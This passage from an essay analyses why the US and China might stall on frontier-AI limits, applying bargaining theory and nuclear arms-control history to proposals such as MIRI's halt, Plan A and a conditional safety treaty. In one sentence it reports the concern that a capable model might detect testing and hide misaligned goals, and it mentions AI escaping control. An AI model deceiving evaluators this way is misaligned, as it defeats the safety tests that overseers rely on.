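Fifty months is at the upper end of what the model gives for these inputs. The same model has other solutions in which one side is likely to concede at the start, and in Fearon's own example the sides reach a deal within a year 63% of the time, even in the slowest case. He also allows only two possible deals. When negotiators can choose among many compromises and know each other's preferences, most models predict immediate agreement, though long standoffs can return when those preferences are uncertain. Iklé and Leites (1961) warned in *Political Negotiation as a Process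 of Modifying Utilities* that such theory gives at best broad generalisations about political negotiations. The fifty-month example can't forecast how long real talks will last, but it shows which changes in the terms should speed them up.

### Waiting for a stronger position

A government that expects to grow stronger may gain from waiting even if its rival never tires. With the same numbers, accepting the worse deal now is worth 100, and waiting a month loses 2. If that wait makes the deal worth g more in every later month, it adds about 100g, so waiting is worthwhile whenever g is more than 0.02. A leader that expects each month of progress to improve its eventual terms by just over 2% has reason to keep putting off signing.

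John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, reasoned in much this way in a June 1955 memo that Fearon quotes. Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that America's greater potential gave it "maximum bargaining power", which it should not give up for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the same period and concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. Fearon thinks that Dulles and President Eisenhower did regard the race as costly but expected the Soviet Union, which lasted another 36 years, to give way first in the wider Cold War.

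Bessent's argument for keeping the American lead is equally consistent with following Dulles's plan and with never wanting a limit. To tell which the US government intends, one would need to know whether anyone in Washington has said how large a lead would be enough to negotiate from.

The follower can also have a reason to delay an agreement. If the leader in Gan's model stopped, the follower would catch up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. A Chinese government that expects its chip industry to close much of the gap in computing power could therefore expect to negotiate from a better position in a few years. However, its gains would have to come from its own research, because discoveries that spread from the leader can narrow the follower's gap but never put it ahead.

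When the leader and the follower both expect to gain ground on each other, at least one of them is wrong, and their disagreement should shrink as results come in. Results may not end a contest of endurance, because both sides can judge the technology correctly and still refuse to concede.

### When power shifts too fast for any deal

A country may refuse even generous terms if the deal would leave it weaker later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how this can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other. The weaker state expects to grow stronger and would like to avoid war by promising the stronger one a large share of the future benefits. But nothing would make it keep that promise once it had grown strong. The stronger state expects this, so it fights while it can still win.

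In Powell's model, bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus before the parties can change the terms. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by force. In the simplest version, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up by Δ, and fighting destroys a fraction d of what the states are fighting over. By fighting now instead of later, the declining state gains Δ of whatever survives, or Δ(1 − d), but loses d. If it is patient enough, it will fight when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d.

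The same reasoning can apply to an AI race if winning it settles the contest as a war would. On Gan's figures, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% in a joint pause and 60% in a race. Racing therefore destroys a third of the expected value, leaving aside the cost of development. The declining country would refuse to pause only if it expected the pause to raise its rival's chance of winning a later race by more than 50 percentage points. If it thought that racing raised the risk of catastrophe only from 10% to 19%, racing would destroy a tenth of the expected value, and a shift of 11 points would be enough to make it refuse. Governments that disagree about the danger of AI will therefore disagree about how much loss of position they can tolerate.

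Even if only one country can be first to superintelligence, two governments could in principle agree on which one it will be. Powell makes the general case with a lottery. If a war would give each side a certain chance of winning an indivisible prize, both would do better by drawing lots with the same odds and skipping the war. But the loser of the draw would not accept the result. Likewise, an agreement on which government goes first would be useless unless the other had a reason to stand aside when the time came.

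Unlike a government that is holding out, the refusing government in Powell's mechanism isn't waiting for a concession. Offering it more money or trade won't help if it expects to be unable to defend those gains later. A slower shift in power might help, as might more frequent chances to adjust the terms before the shift grows large.

### The fear of a permanent second place

China has a further reason to be careful with any agreement that freezes the present order. In The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026), Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The article links this scepticism to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, through which foreign powers won trading rights and territory from China. Chinese officials remain wary of deals that may slow the country's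 development or lock it into second-tier status. Some also suspect that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese technical secrets.

Americans worry about being held back too. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, a former US diplomat who worked on China, says both sides fear chokepoints and the use of AI to coerce them. A few weeks before the September summit, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of copying leading American models and threatened sanctions. Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook".

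A government that fears second place may simply want better terms, including more prestige and a larger share of the AI market, in which case it is bargaining. Or it may fear that the other country will use its advantage to extract further concessions later. Fearon treats this second fear as a commitment problem and says it blocks a deal only if the parties can't divide the gains in a way that preserves their current balance of power.

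That qualification complicates a pause. Preserving the balance would reassure both governments if they were equal, but since they are not, it would preserve the gap that Chinese officials object to. A common ceiling that China is allowed to reach would meet their objection but remove the lead that Bessent relies on.

### What each side doesn't know about the other

A government can also hold out to prove that disagreement hurts it less than the other side thinks. In a second version of Fearon's model, each state knows how much disagreement hurts it but not how much it hurts its rival. The winner gets 1 a month, the loser gets nothing, and the monthly harm to each state, c, is between 1 and 2. Each state holds out for (1/r) × ln[c/(2(c − 1))] months before it gives in. At a discount rate r of 1%, a state holds out for 170 months if c is 1.1, 41 months if c is 1.5, and about 5 months if c is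 1.9.

In this model, a state gains nothing by saying that continued disagreement does it little harm, because every state would say the same. It has to endure the harm to be believed. For AI, the hidden facts include how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is and how much its leaders mind finishing second. Outsiders cannot measure either of these the way they might count chips.

Uncertainty about the other side explains a dispute less well the longer it lasts. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war the fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve well, yet many of these wars continue. Better information can even end the search for a deal. Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler in the 1930s partly because they did not know how much he wanted. Once Britain understood his aims better, it was unwilling to satisfy them. Learning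 what the other intends to do with superintelligence could make Washington and Beijing either more or less willing to reach an agreement.

Informal meetings of experts and former officials, which diplomats call Track Two, let governments test ideas without committing themselves. China cut off direct military talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Beran told KPBS that the Biden administration then used Track Two meetings to suggest ways to resume them. It went on to negotiate through official channels, and the leaders agreed in 2023 to restore the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credits years of quiet discussion for the 2024 understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both accounts come from participants, who have some reason to value their own work, but the sequence of events fits what they describe.

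### Opponents at home

A president may want a deal but be unable to get it approved at home. Mayer (2009), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, points out that an agreement in the national interest still creates losers, who often have the power to block it. The toughest bargaining may then take place within a country. Meanwhile its delegation keeps repeating the same offer, which the other government can mistake for holding out.

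In the United States, those likely to lose from a limit include AI developers, chipmakers and investors in data centres. They don't need a formal veto to block an agreement. Fearon notes that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff could not overrule Eisenhower on arms control but could testify against him in Congress, which in some circumstances had the same effect as a veto. He also suggests that governments stick to a few fixed positions partly because each new offer requires them to rebuild agreement among agencies and interest groups. China has no comparable legislature, but its security agencies and AI companies could still oppose inspections in the government's internal debates.

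### Talks held for their side effects

Some governments negotiate without much interest in an agreement. The American strategist Fred Iklé used the term "side effects" for the other things they get out of talks, such as propaganda, intelligence about the opponent, and influence on third parties. A government pursuing these may prefer that the talks continue without a result.

Another example is "Open Skies", a US proposal at the 1955 Geneva summit that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. In Fearon's account, Dulles backed the proposal less as a step towards arms control than as a way to relieve pressure from the public and allies while the United States pursued an arms race that was going well for it.

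The AI dialogue also has an outside audience. Bessent said in November that the two countries should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). American diplomats accuse China of using dialogue for political gain, and *MAD problem* gives the climate talks that Beijing ended after Pelosi's visit as an example. That episode shows that Beijing will sacrifice a useful dialogue over an unrelated quarrel, but it doesn't show that the climate talks had been insincere, since China also suspended the military talks and later returned to them.

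### Telling stalling from honest disagreement

Stalling and honest disagreement both produce no deal at first. The simplest way to tell them apart is to meet the stated objection and see whether the other side then agrees. In the 1950s and 1960s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, saying that the United States would use them for spying. In 1972, once satellites could count missile sites and anti-missile defences without anyone entering the country, Moscow accepted limits on both. Its objection to inspectors had been real, and the superpowers could reach a deal without them.

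Some American objections about verification were less sincere. Eisenhower administration officials told the public that they could not verify disarmament, but Evangelista found that they believed a build-up would serve the country better anyway. Fearon adds that US military leaders who complained about verifying the 1972 agreement often disliked its terms and used verification as an acceptable excuse.

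A government's spending is another clue to whether verification is its main concern. A government that wants a deal but can't check compliance should be working hard on better ways to check. If it mentions verification at every meeting but pays for no inspectors, test sites or joint technical work, its main concern is probably something else. Spending is imperfect evidence, however, because a government might fund the same research to monitor its rival without any agreement.

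Governments may also honestly disagree about facts. Two governments that estimate different odds of catastrophe will want different limits, and shared test results should bring them closer together. A stalling government will find reasons to keep its position whatever the results. Fearon lists scientific disputes, complexity and the time needed to win domestic support among the ordinary causes of slow negotiations, so several months without progress on such a technical subject should not arouse much suspicion.

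As of late November 2026, neither government has publicly offered the other a limit on frontier AI, so the public record can't show that either is stalling over one. Fearon expects that when nobody thinks they could enforce a deal, governments will discuss how monitoring might work, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. The two governments' hotline and promise to meet again look more like these vague agreements than like stalling.

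The evidence about motives is weak. China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum but accepted a bilateral dialogue, so it did not use the dispute over the forum as an excuse to avoid talking. If Dodge and Hochberg were right that China wants controls, Beijing would probably be pressing for a limit, but its public statements contain no such offer. The Wire China interviewed an author who visited AI institutes and technology companies in four Chinese cities and was surprised that people there brought up AI safety unprompted. Contacts in the Biden administration had led the author to expect otherwise. This suggests that researchers and companies are interested in AI safety, but it is little evidence of what Xi would sign.

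The incident channel offers a low-stakes test of each government's intentions, because settling its details would hardly affect either country's position in the race. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nearly two months after the September summit, public statements included no details on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If those details are still unsettled after several more rounds of talks, it will be reasonable to suspect that at least one government values the announcement more than the channel.

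More informative evidence would come from an actual proposal:

- If China rejects a freeze at current levels but accepts a common ceiling that it can reach, its concern is probably rank.
- If American demands rise each time an American laboratory pulls ahead, Washington is probably waiting for a stronger position.
- If either government refuses generous terms and keeps asking what happens after the pause, it probably fears a shift in power.
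- If a leader endorses a text and then fails to get it past legislators or companies, the obstacle is at home.
- If a government makes its main concession just before a deadline that it can't extend, it was probably holding out.

### Which remedy fits which motive

| Motive | Remedy that may help | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hoping that the other side will concede | Side payments that narrow the gap between the deals, or a higher cost of delay for both | The winner keeps the payment small, or both sides learn to live with the cost. |
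| Expecting a stronger position later | An interim limit on both sides during the talks | One side continues in secret, or the interim limit becomes too comfortable. |
| Fear of a shift in power under the deal | Terms that slow the shift, with frequent chances to adjust them | Power moves in a sudden jump between reviews. |
| Fear of a permanent second place | A common ceiling that the follower may reach | The leader refuses to give up its lead. |
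| Uncertainty about the other side's resolve | Informal talks, and costly steps that a bluffing government would avoid | Each side learns that the other wants something unacceptable. |
| Opposition at home | Compensation for the domestic losers | The losers want more than the government can pay. |
| Interest in side effects only | Private talks on small tasks with dates and named staff | The talks end once they have no audience. |

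In the worked example, the expected delay drops from 50 months to 20 if the winner pays the loser 0.5 a month. The two deals become worth 2.5 and 1.5, and the prize falls to 100. Each side loses 2.5 for every month it waits, so it concedes at a rate of 2.5% a month. Mayer also proposes side payments within a country. A government could use them to compensate AI companies for lost business, for instance by paying for safety research on chips the companies already own.

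Interim limits work less well against a government that is holding out. A temporary halt to larger training runs stops either country from improving its position during the talks, but also makes disagreement easier to sustain. In the example, each side loses 1 a month while they disagree. If the halt cut that loss to zero, the expected delay would double to 100 months. If each side instead gained 0.5 a month, the delay would be 200 months, and at a gain of 1 neither side would have a reason to concede. The extra delay may be acceptable if the halt keeps the danger low. Otherwise the interim terms need to be clearly worse for both governments than a final agreement.

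Pressure to avoid delay is most useful when it affects both sides and neither can remove it. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, negotiators made their main concessions in May 1967, just before the US delegation's authority from Congress expired. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let such deadlines pass three times because they had reason to expect extensions. In the 1980s, France and Germany could also put pressure on Britain by threatening to form a trade area without it. The United States and China can't threaten each other in that way, since an agreement that left out either of them would not limit frontier AI.

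Pressure on one side alone is riskier. Tighter American chip controls might help in bargaining, since in Fearon's version with private information, the state that loses more from disagreement gives in sooner. But they also slow China's progress, which strengthens the fear that Washington wants to keep it in second place, and they might even persuade Beijing to refuse talks until its own chips improve.

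Chips would be the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for a limit, but they would also help China catch up. An American government that already fears a shift in power would find them hard to offer. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That would also make it harder to trade chips for restraint. Lower tariffs may be easier to offer, because they have less effect on who leads in AI and the same economic officials already negotiate both subjects.

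## Choosing between full compliance and conditional terms

Two governments that both want to limit frontier AI still have to decide who gives something up first. If the United States stopped its largest training runs in January and China promised to stop in June, the United States would carry all the risk for five months. A government that demands full compliance puts all of that risk on the other side, which has to meet every obligation before it receives anything in return, while conditional terms divide or postpone the risk.

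### Five forms of commitment

Libya came close to accepting terms that required full compliance before any benefits. In December 2003 it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions during 2004, after the main nuclear equipment had left the country. Libya had no way to get the equipment back if the United States reversed its policy. While NATO was bombing Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry described the bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

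With matched steps, the parties divide the exchange into parts, and each delivers its next part only after the other has delivered. The party that moves first in a round can lose only what it hands over in that round.

Under a danger trigger, development stays unrestricted until an agreed event occurs, such as a failed safety test, so nobody gives up anything when signing. The risk comes later and falls first on the leader, whose models will probably reach the dangerous level first. If the agreement stops only the model that failed, the follower can continue until its own model fails the same test, and by then it will have caught up.

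Under a joining condition, the limit starts only when named states have joined. This protects early joiners but gives every named state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them never have.

A lapse clause releases each party from an agreement if another party breaches it, as in the reservations that Britain and France attached to the 1925 ban on poison gas. An honest party is at risk from the moment another party starts cheating until it discovers the cheating.

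| Form | What acceptance suggests | What refusal suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance first | The government badly needs the return, or the obligation costs it little. | Very little, since an honest government may also doubt that the other side will pay. |
| Matched steps | Little at first, because a cheat can afford small steps. | A good deal, because an honest government loses little by trying. |
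| Danger trigger | Little at signature, and more if the government accepts a specific test. | It expects to reach the trigger soon, or it distrusts the testers. |
| Joining condition | Little, as long as another named state is sure to stay out. | For the last state outside, that it prefers to have no limit or wants a price for joining. |
| Lapse clause | Little, because accepting the clause costs nothing. | It fears that the other side will invent a breach in order to leave. |

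A government can learn more from a rival's refusal of a small demand than from its refusal of a large one. In an invented example, a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or to be planning to cheat. An honest rival would accept a demand for full compliance 30% of the time and a cheat 10% of the time, so a refusal raises the chance that the rival is a cheat only from 50% to 56%. If the government instead offers a small matched step, which an honest rival would accept 90% of the time and a cheat 60%, a refusal raises that chance from 50% to 80%.

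Acceptance, by contrast, is more informative after the large demand. It lowers the chance that the rival is a cheat to 25%, compared with 40% after the small demand. But the rival refuses the large demand 80% of the time, so the government that makes it will usually learn almost nothing.

### Dividing one exchange into steps

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a country could gain 12 by taking everything the other side delivers in one large exchange and then breaking its own promise, while the continuing deal is worth 4 to it if it keeps the promise. It will cheat. The other side can predict this and will refuse to deliver, so the exchange fails even if both countries would have been better off with it.

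If the two sides divide the exchange into four steps of 3, a country that cheats at any step gains 3 but loses a deal worth 4. It therefore has a reason to comply at each step until the value of continuing falls below 3. The table compares the gain from cheating with the value of continuing at each step.

| What changes | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | All four steps pass |
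| Value of continuing falls by 0.6 a step | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3.4 | 3 and 2.8 | | Fails at step 3 |
| Gain from cheating grows by 20% a step | 3 and 4 | 3.6 and 4 | 4.3 and 4 | | Fails at step 3 |
| Cheating at any step takes the whole prize | 12 and 4 | | | | Fails at step 1 |

Continuing may become less valuable to a country once it has received the best parts of the deal. In the extreme case, nothing of value remains after step 4, so the country that receives the last instalment has no reason to keep its word. The other side will then withhold that instalment, which makes step 3 the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to step 1. To avoid this, both sides need some benefit that continues after the last step, such as trade or the other side's restraint.

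The gain from cheating may grow because AI keeps advancing during inspections. If each step takes six months to carry out and check, four steps take two years. Six smaller steps would leave more room for error at each one but take three years.

The last row is the most serious difficulty for AI. The United States could deliver chips to China a quarter at a time, which would limit what China could gain by cheating. A pause is harder to divide into steps. If a secret project could win the race, a country that has honoured three steps can still win by cheating at the fourth. Matched steps help only if each one also reduces the ability to break out. For instance, each country could put another quarter of its chips under inspection at each step. Both would know about the chips not yet under inspection, so neither could use them to surprise the other.

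### What a good compliance record shows

Success with small steps can mislead the parties about how a larger one would go, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their agreements with little threat of punishment. The Chayeses concluded that breaches come mainly from unclear rules and from governments that lack the means to comply, so help and discussion do more good than penalties.

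Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that governments choose which agreements to sign, and mostly sign those that require little of them. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a deeper agreement usually increases the gain from cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. A high rate of compliance with shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a deep one without penalties.

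By this argument, the superpowers' good compliance record under the unratified SALT II is less impressive, because its caps were close to the forces each side already had. Developers would comply equally well with a compute threshold set above anything they planned to train. The US–China incident channel would also have an equally good record if each government reported only what the other would find out anyway.

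Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the agreement. Deep agreements can also hold for years. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty's unusually intrusive inspections fit the argument, but the missiles were also easier to give up because the Cold War was ending.

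### MIRI's halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a very demanding agreement. Their draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research that would make AI more capable. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so companies have already released models that exceed the proposed limit.

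Every party takes on these obligations in full when the agreement takes effect, regardless of safety test results. In return, the other parties restrain themselves too, and each party may keep using existing AI under supervision. Countries that stay out are not allowed to have large numbers of AI chips. The United States and China run the agreement together, and any change needs the consent of both, so the limit stays unchanged when they disagree.

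Scher and colleagues would not wait for a danger signal, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, and the finished model may already have it by the time a test finds it. Governments would then have to control the use of that model as well as the training of new ones, which requires more invasive checks. Chips would also spread while governments waited, making them harder to track.

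They concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such terms, so they propose a path in six stages, which they call hypothetical. In the first, the two leaders make a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second adds secure channels, confidential yearly disclosures about important AI systems and advance notice of major training runs. In the third, the governments negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage, and in the last two the world solves the safety problems and then builds superintelligence.

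This path makes it easier to start, but it doesn't divide the hardest part into smaller steps. Neither country has to cut its training until the fourth stage, when both have to accept the ban, the chip controls and the research limits together. In the illustration, that is still an exchange of 12. Compliance in the earlier stages would be weak evidence that either country would comply in the fourth, for the reason that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave. A draft closer to matched steps would lower the permitted training compute in several rounds and bring chips under inspection in batches.

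Another objection is that a long halt will collapse before it has achieved its purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years, and to the START treaties, which held for a few decades before tensions over Ukraine undid them. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might fail. They reply that alignment, making AI pursue the goals people intend, may take decades to solve, and that leaders can shorten a long halt if alignment turns out to be easier. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

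### Plan A's shared ceiling

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks governments should do. The plan combines matched steps with a lapse clause. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They locate existing chips and move them into data centres that both countries can audit. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and in the scenario they delay superintelligence until 2040.

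Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that if the deal breaks down, the data centres built since the deal should be destroyed (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). By then the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so a new race would go much faster than the old one. Destroying the new data centres would return both sides roughly to where they started. In the illustration, the gain from cheating would then no longer grow at each step.

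Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects the United States to give up little by going first, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow down too. Gan's simulation makes a similar assumption. A short American slowdown would also help test China's willingness to cooperate, because China could match it with little sacrifice and would have to explain a refusal.

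Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the terms attractive to China are the ones most likely to lose Washington's support. Those terms would give China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would regard the deal as containment.

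The plan's supporters don't deny that the United States would give up its lead. Kokotajlo argues that the country has its own reasons to accept the plan, since American AI could escape human control or help a president or company take power at home. By Gan's figures, he would be right unless the government thought a race was fairly safe and expected to win it. The dispute is therefore mostly about how dangerous the race is, which better verification won't settle.

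Another criticism of *AI 2040* is that it is only half a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan details how to make computing power visible and how to let each country destroy the other's computing power, but contains almost no procedures for making decisions. The lack of procedures matters most for the ceiling. If American officials think the next generation of models is safe and Chinese officials do not, somebody has to decide whether to raise the ceiling. The MIRI draft would leave it where it is.

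Kokotajlo partly answers this with a comparison to the Second World War. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to stay in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff did when they planned the war against Germany, instead of signing a treaty and going home. He also says the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But the wartime allies had a common enemy whose defeat they could recognise. American and Chinese officials would have to agree on when a problem is solved, and each side would know which answer suited its own companies.

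A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence no longer needed large data centres. Kokotajlo called the worry overstated, since the plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. He resisted a ban on sharing ideas because it would make the risks harder for the public to judge. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable if only the two governments knew such an algorithm and each could run it in secret. No form of commitment seems to solve that problem unless both governments fear the result enough to hold back without being watched.

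Kokotajlo also said in the discussion that a full halt might be better than Plan A. He and his colleagues put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with a danger trigger. Developers above a compute threshold would have to let public AI safety institutes examine their models during training. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk in a model, member governments would have to ensure that its development stopped. The treaty would ideally cover military AI too. It leaves the choice of threshold to the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty can work only if the United States and China are members, but they do not make this a formal condition for it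 to take effect.

A government that doubts the danger can sign a conditional treaty more easily than a ban. It accepts audits now and, if it is right about the technology, may never have to pause. Because the treaty requires little until the conditions for a pause are met, a good record in its early years would not show that either country would obey an order to pause.

The main difficulty is that safety tests are weak, as Scholefield and colleagues themselves say. They quote the UK's institute as saying that tests cannot certify that a system is safe. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the result, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. Kokotajlo also warns that a capable model with the wrong goals might realise it is being tested and hide those goals until it no longer needs to.

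A second problem is that a positive result doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous. If a model can't answer hard questions about biology, it probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but being able to answer them doesn't mean that it can. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, therefore wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help. Such tests would provide more convincing evidence but take longer.

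The draft also leaves the burden of proof unclear. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and it requires a pause if they determine that it does. An inconclusive test meets neither condition. If developers must stop when a test is inconclusive, the treaty comes close to MIRI's halt for the most advanced models. If they can continue, they may benefit from tests that remain inconclusive.

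Because testing has limits, Scholefield and colleagues also want audits of each developer's security and management. The institutes could also require a safety case, a documented argument that the risks stay below an agreed level. Other high-risk industries already use such checks. They would catch careless companies, but they wouldn't show what a new model can do.

Both governments would have to trust whoever runs the test, however good the test is. Only an American institute might be cleared to examine the most sensitive American models. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese bodies together did similar work. The institutes would have to accept one another's results. After an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, the US government might see a fault that OpenAI could repair, while the Chinese government saw an unacceptable risk. The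 proposed provisions include no rule for settling such a disagreement.

A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary of the treaty raised the problem that leading states may resist costs they see as disproportionate, as they have in climate talks. Scholefield and colleagues suggest sharing the benefits of AI and restricting trade in AI products with countries that don't comply. Those incentives could bring in smaller states, but they would have less effect on the United States, which has the most to lose from a trigger that its own companies will probably reach first.

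### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea faced a demand for full compliance in the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency suspected that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended the withdrawal.

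The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, postponed the dispute over North Korea's past plutonium and began with smaller exchanges. North Korea froze its plutonium reactors and the plant that extracted plutonium from their fuel, with inspectors on site. The United States arranged 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and promised two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003. North Korea had to account fully for its past plutonium only when much of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear parts arrived. It would finish dismantling the old plants when the new reactors were ready.

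The freeze on plutonium held for eight years. Without it, North Korea could have finished two larger reactors and produced enough plutonium for many bombs. Small, matched steps secured this deep commitment after a demand for full disclosure had failed.

The later steps went badly. Oil often arrived late, and workers didn't pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea acquired equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The Framework covered enrichment only by referring to an earlier agreement between the two Koreas. The United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and tested its first bomb in 2006.

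The collapse seems to fit the second row of the table of steps. The promised benefits were repeatedly delayed, and North Korea's next large obligation was the disclosure it had refused to make in 1993. The value of continuing may have fallen below the gain from cheating. But North Korea may have intended from the beginning to keep a route to the bomb, in which case prompt deliveries would have made no difference.

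Other causes of the deal's outcome had little to do with its terms. The threat of sanctions and war in 1994, and a visit by former president Jimmy Carter, helped bring about the deal. Republicans who disliked it won control of Congress two weeks after the signing, and the Bush administration, which took office in 2001, was even more hostile to it. This opposition was part of the reason payments were slow. The case still shows that a party can cheat by moving to an activity that the steps don't cover, which is also the worry about secret algorithmic research under Plan A.

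The Bush administration then demanded complete and irreversible dismantlement, and North Korea kept building weapons. In 2007 negotiators returned to matched steps, which led North Korea to disable parts of its plutonium complex, but the talks broke down the next year over how to verify its declaration. North Korea did not give up its weapons under either approach, though matched steps twice limited its plutonium production for a time.

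### Iran and the demand for zero enrichment

Iran's case offers a longer comparison of the two approaches. In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or, at higher levels, material for bombs. The United States said it would join the talks only if Iran suspended enrichment. Iran refused, claiming a right to enrich. In the spring of 2006 it was operating a single group of 164 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000.

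In November 2013 the United States and five other powers accepted that a final deal could allow Iran limited uranium enrichment. Under the interim agreement that followed, each side took steps in return for the other's. Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted its stock of that material, while the six powers released $4.2 billion of frozen Iranian money in instalments.

Under the final deal of July 2015, Iran had to move first on the largest items. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The United States and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed this work. Iran could not quickly undo these steps, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature. The deal also had a mild lapse clause, in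 which Iran said it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. His administration then demanded that Iran end all enrichment. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them one by one. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far closer to the level needed for a bomb than it had reached before the deal.

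In April 2025 the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, first suggested that Iran could keep some low-level enrichment, then revived the demand that it stop completely. Iran's leaders refused again. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, two days before the next planned round of talks, and the United States joined in nine days later.

A serious argument for demanding zero enrichment from Iran was that a single working centrifuge would prove a breach, whereas inspectors would have to count centrifuges to verify a cap. Two long attempts to negotiate zero enrichment still produced no agreement. Iran refused both when it had 164 centrifuges and when it had thousands, so its refusal was also weak evidence of whether it wanted a bomb.

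Better terms don't fully explain the 2015 deal. Sanctions on Iranian oil had become much harsher in 2012, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 after promising to ease the country's isolation. A demand for zero enrichment, backed by the same sanctions, might have produced something, though Iran had refused it under earlier pressure. The deal's collapse in 2018 followed an American election and was not caused by the use of matched steps. But Trump did object to the terms, complaining that some of the limits would expire and that the deal left out missiles. When an agreement gives one side only part of what it wants, opponents of the agreement on that side can easily argue for demanding the rest.

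Both cases support using conditional terms to get restraint started, and in both the restraint was considerable. They are weaker evidence that such terms can sustain it. The governments also had years to respond when the deals broke down, because enriching uranium and building bombs are slow. They might have much less time if an AI agreement broke down.

### When each form fits

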